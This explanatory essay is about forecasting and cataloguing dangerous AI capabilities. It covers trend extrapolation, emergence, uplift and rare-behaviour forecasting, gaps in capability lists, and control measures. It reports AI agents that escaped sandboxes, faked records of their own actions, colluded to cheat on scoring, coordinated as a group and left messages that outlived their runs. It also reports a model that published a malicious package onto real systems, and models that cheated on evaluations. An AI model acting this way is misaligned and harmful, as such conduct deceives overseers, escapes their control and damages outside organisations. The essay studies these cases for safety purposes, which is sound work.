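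Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real work, which is much messier than a test. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's use of its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

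This objection is strong when time horizons are used to predict when AI will replace a company's employees, but weaker for some dangerous capabilities. An exploit either works or fails, and a copied model either answers a request or doesn't, so these abilities resemble METR's tasks more closely than ordinary office work does. Manipulation and political strategy are much harder to check automatically, and a trend in software tasks is little help in predicting when they will arrive.

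Capability trends have become harder to measure. METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating by models adds to the problem. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of roughly 24 depending on how it scored cheating. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

### What did experts expect?

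Experts can consider things that a trend leaves out, such as a planned change in how companies train models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind combined expert forecasts with tests of the company's Gemini 1.0 models. They tested for four abilities: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and reasoning about themselves. They found some early signs of dangerous capabilities, but no strong ones. They also asked professional forecasters when models would first get high scores on the tests, and the median answers fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the ability.

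Later results for three of the four abilities fit the early part of this range. By the end of 2026, models had changed more minds than champion debaters, taken over well-protected simulated networks and installed working copies of themselves on other computers. The fourth is less clear, because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, but this doesn't show that it could use such knowledge to change its own situation.

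These grades are rough because the later researchers used different tests. A forecast with a five-year range is also hard to get wrong. Forecasts can be graded precisely only if somebody keeps the original test and gives it to each new model, but testers have good reason to replace tests that have become too easy.

Phuong and colleagues also measured how far a model was from success. When a model got stuck on a task, an expert could choose the best of several actions it proposed. Choosing one of eight supplies three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. If a model needs 20 bits of such help over a whole task, its chance of making all the right choices alone is very roughly 1 in 2²⁰, or one in a million. If the next model needs only 5 bits, its chance is about 1 in 32. Both models would probably fail an ordinary test, but the number of bits would show that the second was much closer to success.

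Other forecasts from 2026 were mostly too cautious about software. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, compared with METR's estimate of about 2.

Early in the year, Ajeya Cotra of METR revised her view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and she guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Nobody can check this forecast properly, because METR considered none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but she was right that METR would struggle to build long enough tasks.

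*METR Time Horizons*, another post from early 2026, instead predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly, and the post argued that they couldn't keep up that pace once it made up a large share of their computing costs. The argument is sensible, and growth could still slow in 2027, but there was little sign of a slowdown on easily checked tasks by November 2026.

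Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the 2025 laboratory trial, expecting about five times as many novices with AI to complete the core tasks as did. One possible explanation is that experts underestimate how fast models improve at computer work and overestimate how much this helps someone at a laboratory bench. A few cases can't establish such a pattern, but they are a good reason not to correct every forecast in the same direction.

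### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Trends can predict an ability only if it grows gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that many abilities don't. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better. If dangerous abilities emerge like this, a model could fail every hacking test and its slightly larger successor could pass.

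Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and a test marks the answer correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability *q*, its score is *q*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
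|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays close to zero for a long time before climbing steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement looked much more gradual. They also made image-processing models appear to improve in jumps just by choosing a harsher measure.

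A tester who knows that the chance per digit has risen from 60% to 70% to 80% can predict the rise in the second column. The same approach could work for a cyberattack if testers record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes.

However, the danger can still appear suddenly. A bank loses money only when an attack succeeds, so a measure that gives no credit for partial success may be the one that matters. A model that completes 90% of the steps in a robbery may still steal nothing, and a fairly small improvement could then allow it to complete the theft.

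The steps of a dangerous task are also harder to identify than the digits of a number. Testers have to choose their measures while the model still fails. A researcher who looks for a smoother measure after an ability has appeared will often find one, but this doesn't show that she would have known to use it beforehand.

### A warning sign inside the model

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly during the training of a single model, even when measured on a smooth scale. One is induction, the ability to continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Captain Ferreira", a model with this ability can predict "Ferreira" the next time "Captain" appears.

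Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined how well several small public models could copy a repeated sequence. Their advantage on repeated text went from almost none at one training checkpoint to very large at the next. The measure has no strict pass/fail threshold, so the scoring can't easily explain the jump. However, the developers had published only occasional checkpoints, and the change may look smoother with more frequent ones.

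Howe then tried to predict the jump. Researchers already knew that a model learns to look back at the previous word, or piece of a word, before it learns induction. He trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points and measured when this simpler skill formed inside each one. Induction followed a median of 975 training steps later, so the warning lasted about 15% of the training time. He used half of the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and induction began within it for all 15 of the others.

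The usual measure of progress in training is how well a model predicts text overall. This measure ranked the models about equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, so in effect it detected the ability as it appeared.

Howe also tried to make his rule fail. He built an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without induction, then used it to train ten models that could not learn induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten, so the simple rule raised ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required the model's behaviour to have started changing, raised none.

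The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed to hold when the models' learning speed changed. A proportional rule worked better: induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared. If the sign appears at step 5,000, the rule predicts induction at around step 5,950. Howe set a range for this rule before testing it on five new models, and all five fell within that range.

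This is one of the few studies to issue forecasts in advance and count the false alarms. But it covers one harmless ability in models small enough to train on one graphics card. Nobody knows what forms inside a model shortly before it becomes good at manipulation, or whether anything distinctive does. A company also trains its largest model once, not thirty times. To find out how often its alarm was false, it would need comparison models that can't acquire the ability. Howe says he has not shown that the method works for frontier models.

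### Predicting one result from others

A tester can also try to predict a result that is expensive or dangerous to measure from results that are cheap and safe to measure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, based largely on human cognition, that rate how much a question demands of abilities such as attention, reasoning and subject knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as its time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Together, these levels form a profile of the model.

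Suppose a fraud requires level 4 knowledge of banking, level 3 planning and level 3 understanding of other people. A model at levels 5, 2 and 4 in these abilities would probably fail because its planning is too weak. If its successor had level 4 planning and the same other abilities, a tester could predict, without asking either model to attempt the fraud, that the successor would probably succeed.

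Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. The profiles were better than the competing methods at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. This makes profiles promising for predicting which ability will appear, since they can help predict performance on a task that nobody has tested.

But the questions in the study were mostly short, while a real fraud may take weeks and involve people who change their minds. The ratings also have to be right. If the fraud depends mainly on something that none of the scales covers, the prediction will fail even if the profile is accurate. A profile also describes an existing model, so a tester who wants to know about next year's model has to forecast its profile first.

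Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more direct method for predicting uplift. They define uplift as a ratio, *U*, which is how well people do with AI divided by how well they do without it. Trials with human participants take months, so they suggest using past trials to learn how uplift relates to benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models:

*U* ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

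Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight for how much that score changes the predicted uplift. For example, suppose two biology benchmarks have weights of 1 and 2. A model that scored 0.6 and 0.4 would have a predicted uplift of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If its successor scored 0.8 and 0.7, the prediction would rise to 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. A company that had set its limit at 2 would run a full trial before releasing the successor. Vaccaro and colleagues expect different dangers to need different benchmarks, such as biology exams for weapons and exploit-writing for hacking.

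They propose the formula but don't fit it to data, and there is still little data to fit. Their review of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for several different tasks. The ratios can also vary for the same model on the same kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card reported 2.1 for drafting plans to obtain a biological weapon, while a later system card reported 1.5. With so few and such noisy results, a formula that uses several benchmarks could fit the existing ratios perfectly and still be unable to predict new ones.

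For the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, the forecasters' expectations implied an uplift ratio of 27 ÷ 12, or about 2.3. The observed ratio was 5.2 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.8, though this figure is very imprecise. The gap is a warning that a formula fitted only to written plans could easily lead evaluators to mistake a model's knowledge for practical help. The method seems most useful for comparing closely related models and deciding which of them needs a trial first.

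### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers can also miss an ability that a model shows very rarely. A company might ask a model ten thousand questions before release and see nothing harmful, but users may then ask it a billion.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict the results of a large one. They estimate how likely each question is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. They then use the riskiest questions to estimate how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases.

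If we write the highest probability as 1 in 10ˣ, *x* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose *x* is 7 for the first hundred questions and 5 for the first thousand. Multiplying by 5/7 for each further tenfold increase gives the rest of the table.

| Questions | Exponent | Riskiest question produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 time in 10 million |
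| 1,000 | 5 | 1 time in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 1 time in about 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 1 time in about 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1 time in about 66 |

The figures are invented, but they show how a behaviour that looks impossible in a test of a thousand questions can be fairly easy to produce with the worst question in a million. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as explaining how to make dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as the test contained.

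The method forecasts what an existing model will do when more people use it, so it can't predict what the next model will be able to do. It also assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the users' questions. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary customers if the company tests with realistic requests. But a criminal who keeps rewriting his question until the model answers is not drawing at random from that population, and he may find the worst question long before the millionth attempt.

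## What do the lists miss?

Shevlane and colleagues published their list in 2023, and we can now check it against real events. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, and investigators have described in detail what the agents did.

In hindsight, a vague phrase can look like a prediction, so the table counts an ability as listed only if the wording would probably have led a tester in 2023 to test for it. Mistakes made by people also shouldn't count against a list of what models can do.

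| What happened in 2026 | Closest text from 2023 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes | Self-proliferation includes breaking out of a local environment | Yes |
| Agents broke into other organisations' computers | Cyber-offence | Yes |
| Agents faked parts of the records of their own actions | Deception covers fooling humans, and self-proliferation covers exploiting weak monitoring after release | Partly |
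| Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together to cheat | Collusion is a behaviour that tests of propensity should look for | Only as a propensity |
| Hundreds of agents organised themselves | Self-proliferation includes one model operating many other AI systems | No |
| A contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake | A separate warning says that a badly managed test could cause harm | No, but it isn't a capability |
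| Models mistook real companies for part of a simulation | Situational awareness covers telling tests from real use | The ability is listed, but not its failure |

The entry on breaking out is the clearest success. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a model that exploits a flaw in the system it runs on, and OpenAI's agents got out that way. Testers could act on the entry immediately, and ARC Evals was already building tests of self-proliferation in 2023.

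The 2023 text on collusion was less useful. It suggests checking whether a model "can be induced into collusion with other AI systems against human interests", but nobody induced OpenAI's agents to collude. A tester who followed that wording might have had one AI system invite another to cheat. That would have measured a model's willingness to join in, but not its ability to find other agents and set up a way to communicate with them.

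The most important gap is the ability of many agents to organise themselves. The closest entry, self-proliferation, involves one model running many others, but OpenAI's agents had all started separately. According to Wijk and colleagues, they developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator, often through other agents. Some agents set up automatic messages that would tell the others about the scoring program after their own runs had ended.

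Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. If they are right, a test of one agent can seriously underestimate what many copies of it can do together. But the agents also duplicated work, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

This gap in the 2023 list could have been noticed before the attack. *PropensityBench* included undesirable coordination between agents in 2025, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for collusion the same year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still had no separate category for this risk when the attack happened.

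### When a lack of ability is dangerous

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the faulty tests to a misunderstanding with its contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines had internet access. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

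Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Irregular said that no model escaped a sandbox and that the company had no "current open issues". A checklist for testers might have prevented such a mistake, but a capability list couldn't have. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that, in the extreme case, a poorly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation.

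The list also treats situational awareness only as a danger. In Anthropic's incidents, the danger came from models that had too little of it. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendar showed 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped its attack when it concluded its target was real.

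Three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better, but they do show that a model sometimes needs situational awareness to avoid causing harm. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out harm from incompetence, reasoning that existing accuracy tests already covered it. This works for a model that gives bad tax advice, but less well for an expert hacking model that doesn't know what environment it is operating in.

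None of these incidents came close to the scale of harm the list was written for, so entries that played little part in them, such as weapons acquisition and political strategy, may still belong on it.

### Abilities that humans don't have

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even an AI system that only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could outperform humans, because it could run many copies of itself and exchange information with them very quickly.

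Exact copying greatly reduces the training needed to spread a skill. If a skill takes 1,000 hours to learn, a criminal organisation that wants 1,000 people with that skill has to provide a million hours of training. Once a model has learned the skill, its owner can copy the trained weights, and every copy has the skill immediately.

Copies can also share what they learn while they work. A burglar who discovers that a lock is faulty can tell a few friends, but they still have to practise opening it. An agent can post a working program that every other agent can run immediately. OpenAI's agents did this on their message board without any change to their weights.

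Large numbers of copies add to the advantage of speed that MIRI described. Suppose that a security team takes half an hour to stop an attack by 500 agents, each working four times as fast as a human. In that time the agents do:

500 × 4 × 0.5 = 1,000 hours of human work

That is about half a year's work for one person. The figures are invented, and the agents would get less done if they had to wait for one another or for a slow computer. Still, a response quick enough against a human intruder could be much too slow against a group of agents.

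These advantages are hard to put on a capability list because they don't belong to any one model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can copy a weak model as exactly as a strong one. Copying is therefore partly an affordance, and testing one copy at a time won't reveal its effects.

AI systems may also find strategies that humans have never used. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, on how it learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard opening patterns humans had developed over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for better ones. A list of human openings would have been a good forecast of its play early in training but a poor one later. However, a program can practise Go millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Fraud and politics don't allow such practice, so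 human methods may remain a good guide there for longer.

### Combinations and ordinary skills

A model can also be dangerous without being outstanding at anything on the list. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on either hacking or persuasion. A model that scores 60 on both would be exempt. It can't break into a well-protected network by hacking alone, but it can talk a tired employee into revealing a password and then use an ordinary flaw to get further.

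Testing every combination isn't practical, since nine entries form 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more. Testers can instead start from threat models and test whole sequences of steps, as Air and colleagues did when they had an agent break into a computer and install a working copy of itself there. Testing a whole sequence is much harder when one of the steps is persuasion.

Some of the steps need skills that no sensible list would include. To publish its malicious package, Mythos 5 had to create an account, which required an email address. The email provider required a phone number, so the model looked for a free one and then tried to get money to buy one. When both attempts failed, it found another provider that didn't require a number. The model's persistence through this long series of dull obstacles was what mattered. Opening an email account isn't a dangerous capability, and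 listing it would flag almost every agent in use.

Other harms have little to do with attacks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that harm from AI companions and from chatbots that agree too readily with their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Agreeing with people takes no special ability, so a tester looking for impressive skills would ignore it. These harms may not be severe enough for a list of extreme risks, but they suggest that people who write such lists pay more attention to dangers that resemble crimes or wars.

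### Can we predict what a more intelligent system would do?

Perhaps no list can be good enough, because the people who write it have to anticipate a system cleverer than they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is difficult to anticipate and prevent the harmful actions an AI agent might take to achieve even an apparently harmless goal. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. People work hard to find ways around a law when it is in their interest, and a more capable system could search for loopholes much more thoroughly.

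Yet they make some fairly specific predictions. Like Omohundro, they expect self-preservation and power-seeking to emerge whatever the system's original goal. They describe how a system might take control of the mechanism that rewards it, then protect itself and gather resources to keep the rewards coming. They also include persuasion, deception and programming among the abilities it could learn.

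This is consistent if they are predicting what a system would try to achieve, not how. Before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, anyone could have predicted that it would try to win. But its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that, as Silver recalls, Go players wondered whether the human operator had made a mistake.

The comparison with Go also has a weakness. Everyone knew AlphaGo's goal, but Bengio and colleagues infer the likely sub-goals of future systems from a theory like Omohundro's. The theory could be wrong about some of them, in which case even their general predictions would fail.

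If only general predictions are reliable, testers will have trouble knowing what to test. The prediction "breaks out of its environment" was correct, but testers could not have inferred from it that agents would turn a store of software packages into a message board. A more specific prediction would have been easier to test but much more likely to be wrong. So even when a list names the right danger, testers who rely on it can check the wrong routes to that danger.

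Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on agents. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could check an agent's proposed action, estimate how likely it is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high. Judging one proposed action is easier than listing every possible one in advance. But the system would still have to recognise that an unfamiliar action was harmful, and the 2025 paper presents only a research plan.

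### Is the danger in the model or in its surroundings?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people and organisations will mostly remain in control of AI, and that treating it as a normal technology leads to very different ways of reducing its risks. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says that the danger from misuse depends on whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

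Their best example is automatic tools for finding software flaws, such as programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and record what makes it crash. Such tools have been better than humans at this for years, and anyone can download them. On a capability list, they would have counted as superhuman. But defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a core part of computer security.

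Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker needs more than information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

They admit that the change may not go smoothly. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from attacks that use AI.

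One reply is that some abilities are dangerous almost wherever a model is used. Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly low-risk job. The events at OpenAI support this view, since the trouble there began with an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet. An agent that is good at finding software flaws can give itself internet access its operators meant to withhold, so its surroundings depend partly on its abilities.

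This reply works well for hacking and for deception of the people who control the system. It works less well for weapons, because a system that knows how to grow a virus still needs a laboratory. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because a persuasive model can do little without an audience but may be able to talk its way into more access. The objection is a good reason to study a model's surroundings as well as the model itself, but not to stop listing capabilities.

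Defenders still need a list. Nobody would screen DNA orders without first deciding that biological weapons were a danger worth preparing for. The practical disagreement is about what to do once a model has a listed ability. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will mainly try to restrict access to such models, which they think gains only a few months because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. They would rather put the effort into defences. A few months could still help if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run.

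### Looking for surprises

If a list will always have gaps, testers should also look for abilities that nobody has named. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them. Sixteen of these were new and came directly from the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues also opened a public collection where anyone can submit more.

Such a collection can suggest new entries for a list, because it includes behaviour that developers had thought impossible. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because researchers don't submit accounts of experiments in which nothing strange happened, and it leaves out any behaviour that nobody noticed.

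Anthropic's review of its own tests shows how hard it can be to find harmful behaviour. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found attacks on real organisations in six of them. Someone reading the runs at random would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance of finding one of the six. The oldest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

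AI systems can help by reading records and writing new tests. Shevlane and colleagues recommended automated test-writing to cover a wider range of situations, along with tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. But if a model writes the tests it takes, they may share its blind spots.

### Learning from incidents

Anthropic found its six runs through a targeted search. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic started checking whether its own models had also reached the internet from closed tests, and it identified all three incidents the next day. This is good evidence that companies can learn where to look from another company's report.

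In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers share worrying test results with one another and with regulators. They imagined that regulators would keep a list of risky or banned training methods and change it in response to a serious enough report. Regulators could update capability lists the same way. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could add the ability to find other agents, divide work among them and keep a project going when individual agents stop. An evaluator could test for this ability by giving several supposedly isolated agents a hidden way to exchange files and seeing whether they organise themselves.

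A good report has to explain why an incident happened as well as describe it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether copies of a model colluded, whether the model tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

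Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Shevlane and colleagues worried that a report could reveal to competitors how capable an unreleased model was and lead them to speed up their own work. They suggested that companies report unexpected misbehaviour promptly but describe the model's training only in outline.

Reports would be easier to compare if everyone agreed on how to classify incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, note that California's law already counts loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers must report, but that definitions of the term vary widely. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

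- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can stop only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

By these definitions, the Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could end the agents' runs. A scale like this helps avoid false alarms. But it measures damage, and an incident that does little damage can still reveal a new and dangerous ability.

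### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research also offer a way to prepare without a complete list of capabilities. They argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. Their "playbook" therefore concentrates on things that people can decide: where a system is used, what it can access and what it is allowed to do.

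Suppose that a hospital wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The playbook would have the hospital consider three things:

- Deployment context: the hospital decides whether the job is high-stakes and what else would fail if the agent did. A missed payment might stop deliveries of a drug, for example.
- Affordances: it asks whether the agent needs each kind of access, and what else the agent could do with it. An email account for contacting suppliers would also let the agent write to patients or strangers.
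- Permissions: it allows only what the job requires. The agent might pay approved suppliers up to £500 by itself and ask a member of staff about anything larger.

The hospital should also expect that a more advanced agent might persuade a member of staff to give it more access than it needs.

These limits help even if nobody knows what the agent can do. They also protect against ordinary faults, such as an agent that pays the same bill a hundred times. But the playbook still requires some prediction, because its users have to consider every action that an affordance could enable, and that depends on what the system can do. OpenAI, for example, didn't foresee what its agents would do with the package store. The limits also have to actually be in place, as Anthropic's mistake about internet access shows.

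Keeping the limits in place may be harder than setting them. If the agent works well for a year, the hospital will be tempted to raise the £500 limit and let it negotiate contracts too. Stix and colleagues expect people to give AI systems more and more access under economic and strategic pressure of this kind. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a misaligned goal or a simple malfunction could cause loss of control. People would then have to guard against both indefinitely, with monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans.

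The playbook is much less effective against misuse, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer chooses its permissions. The model's access to other people's systems depends mostly on how well they have protected them.
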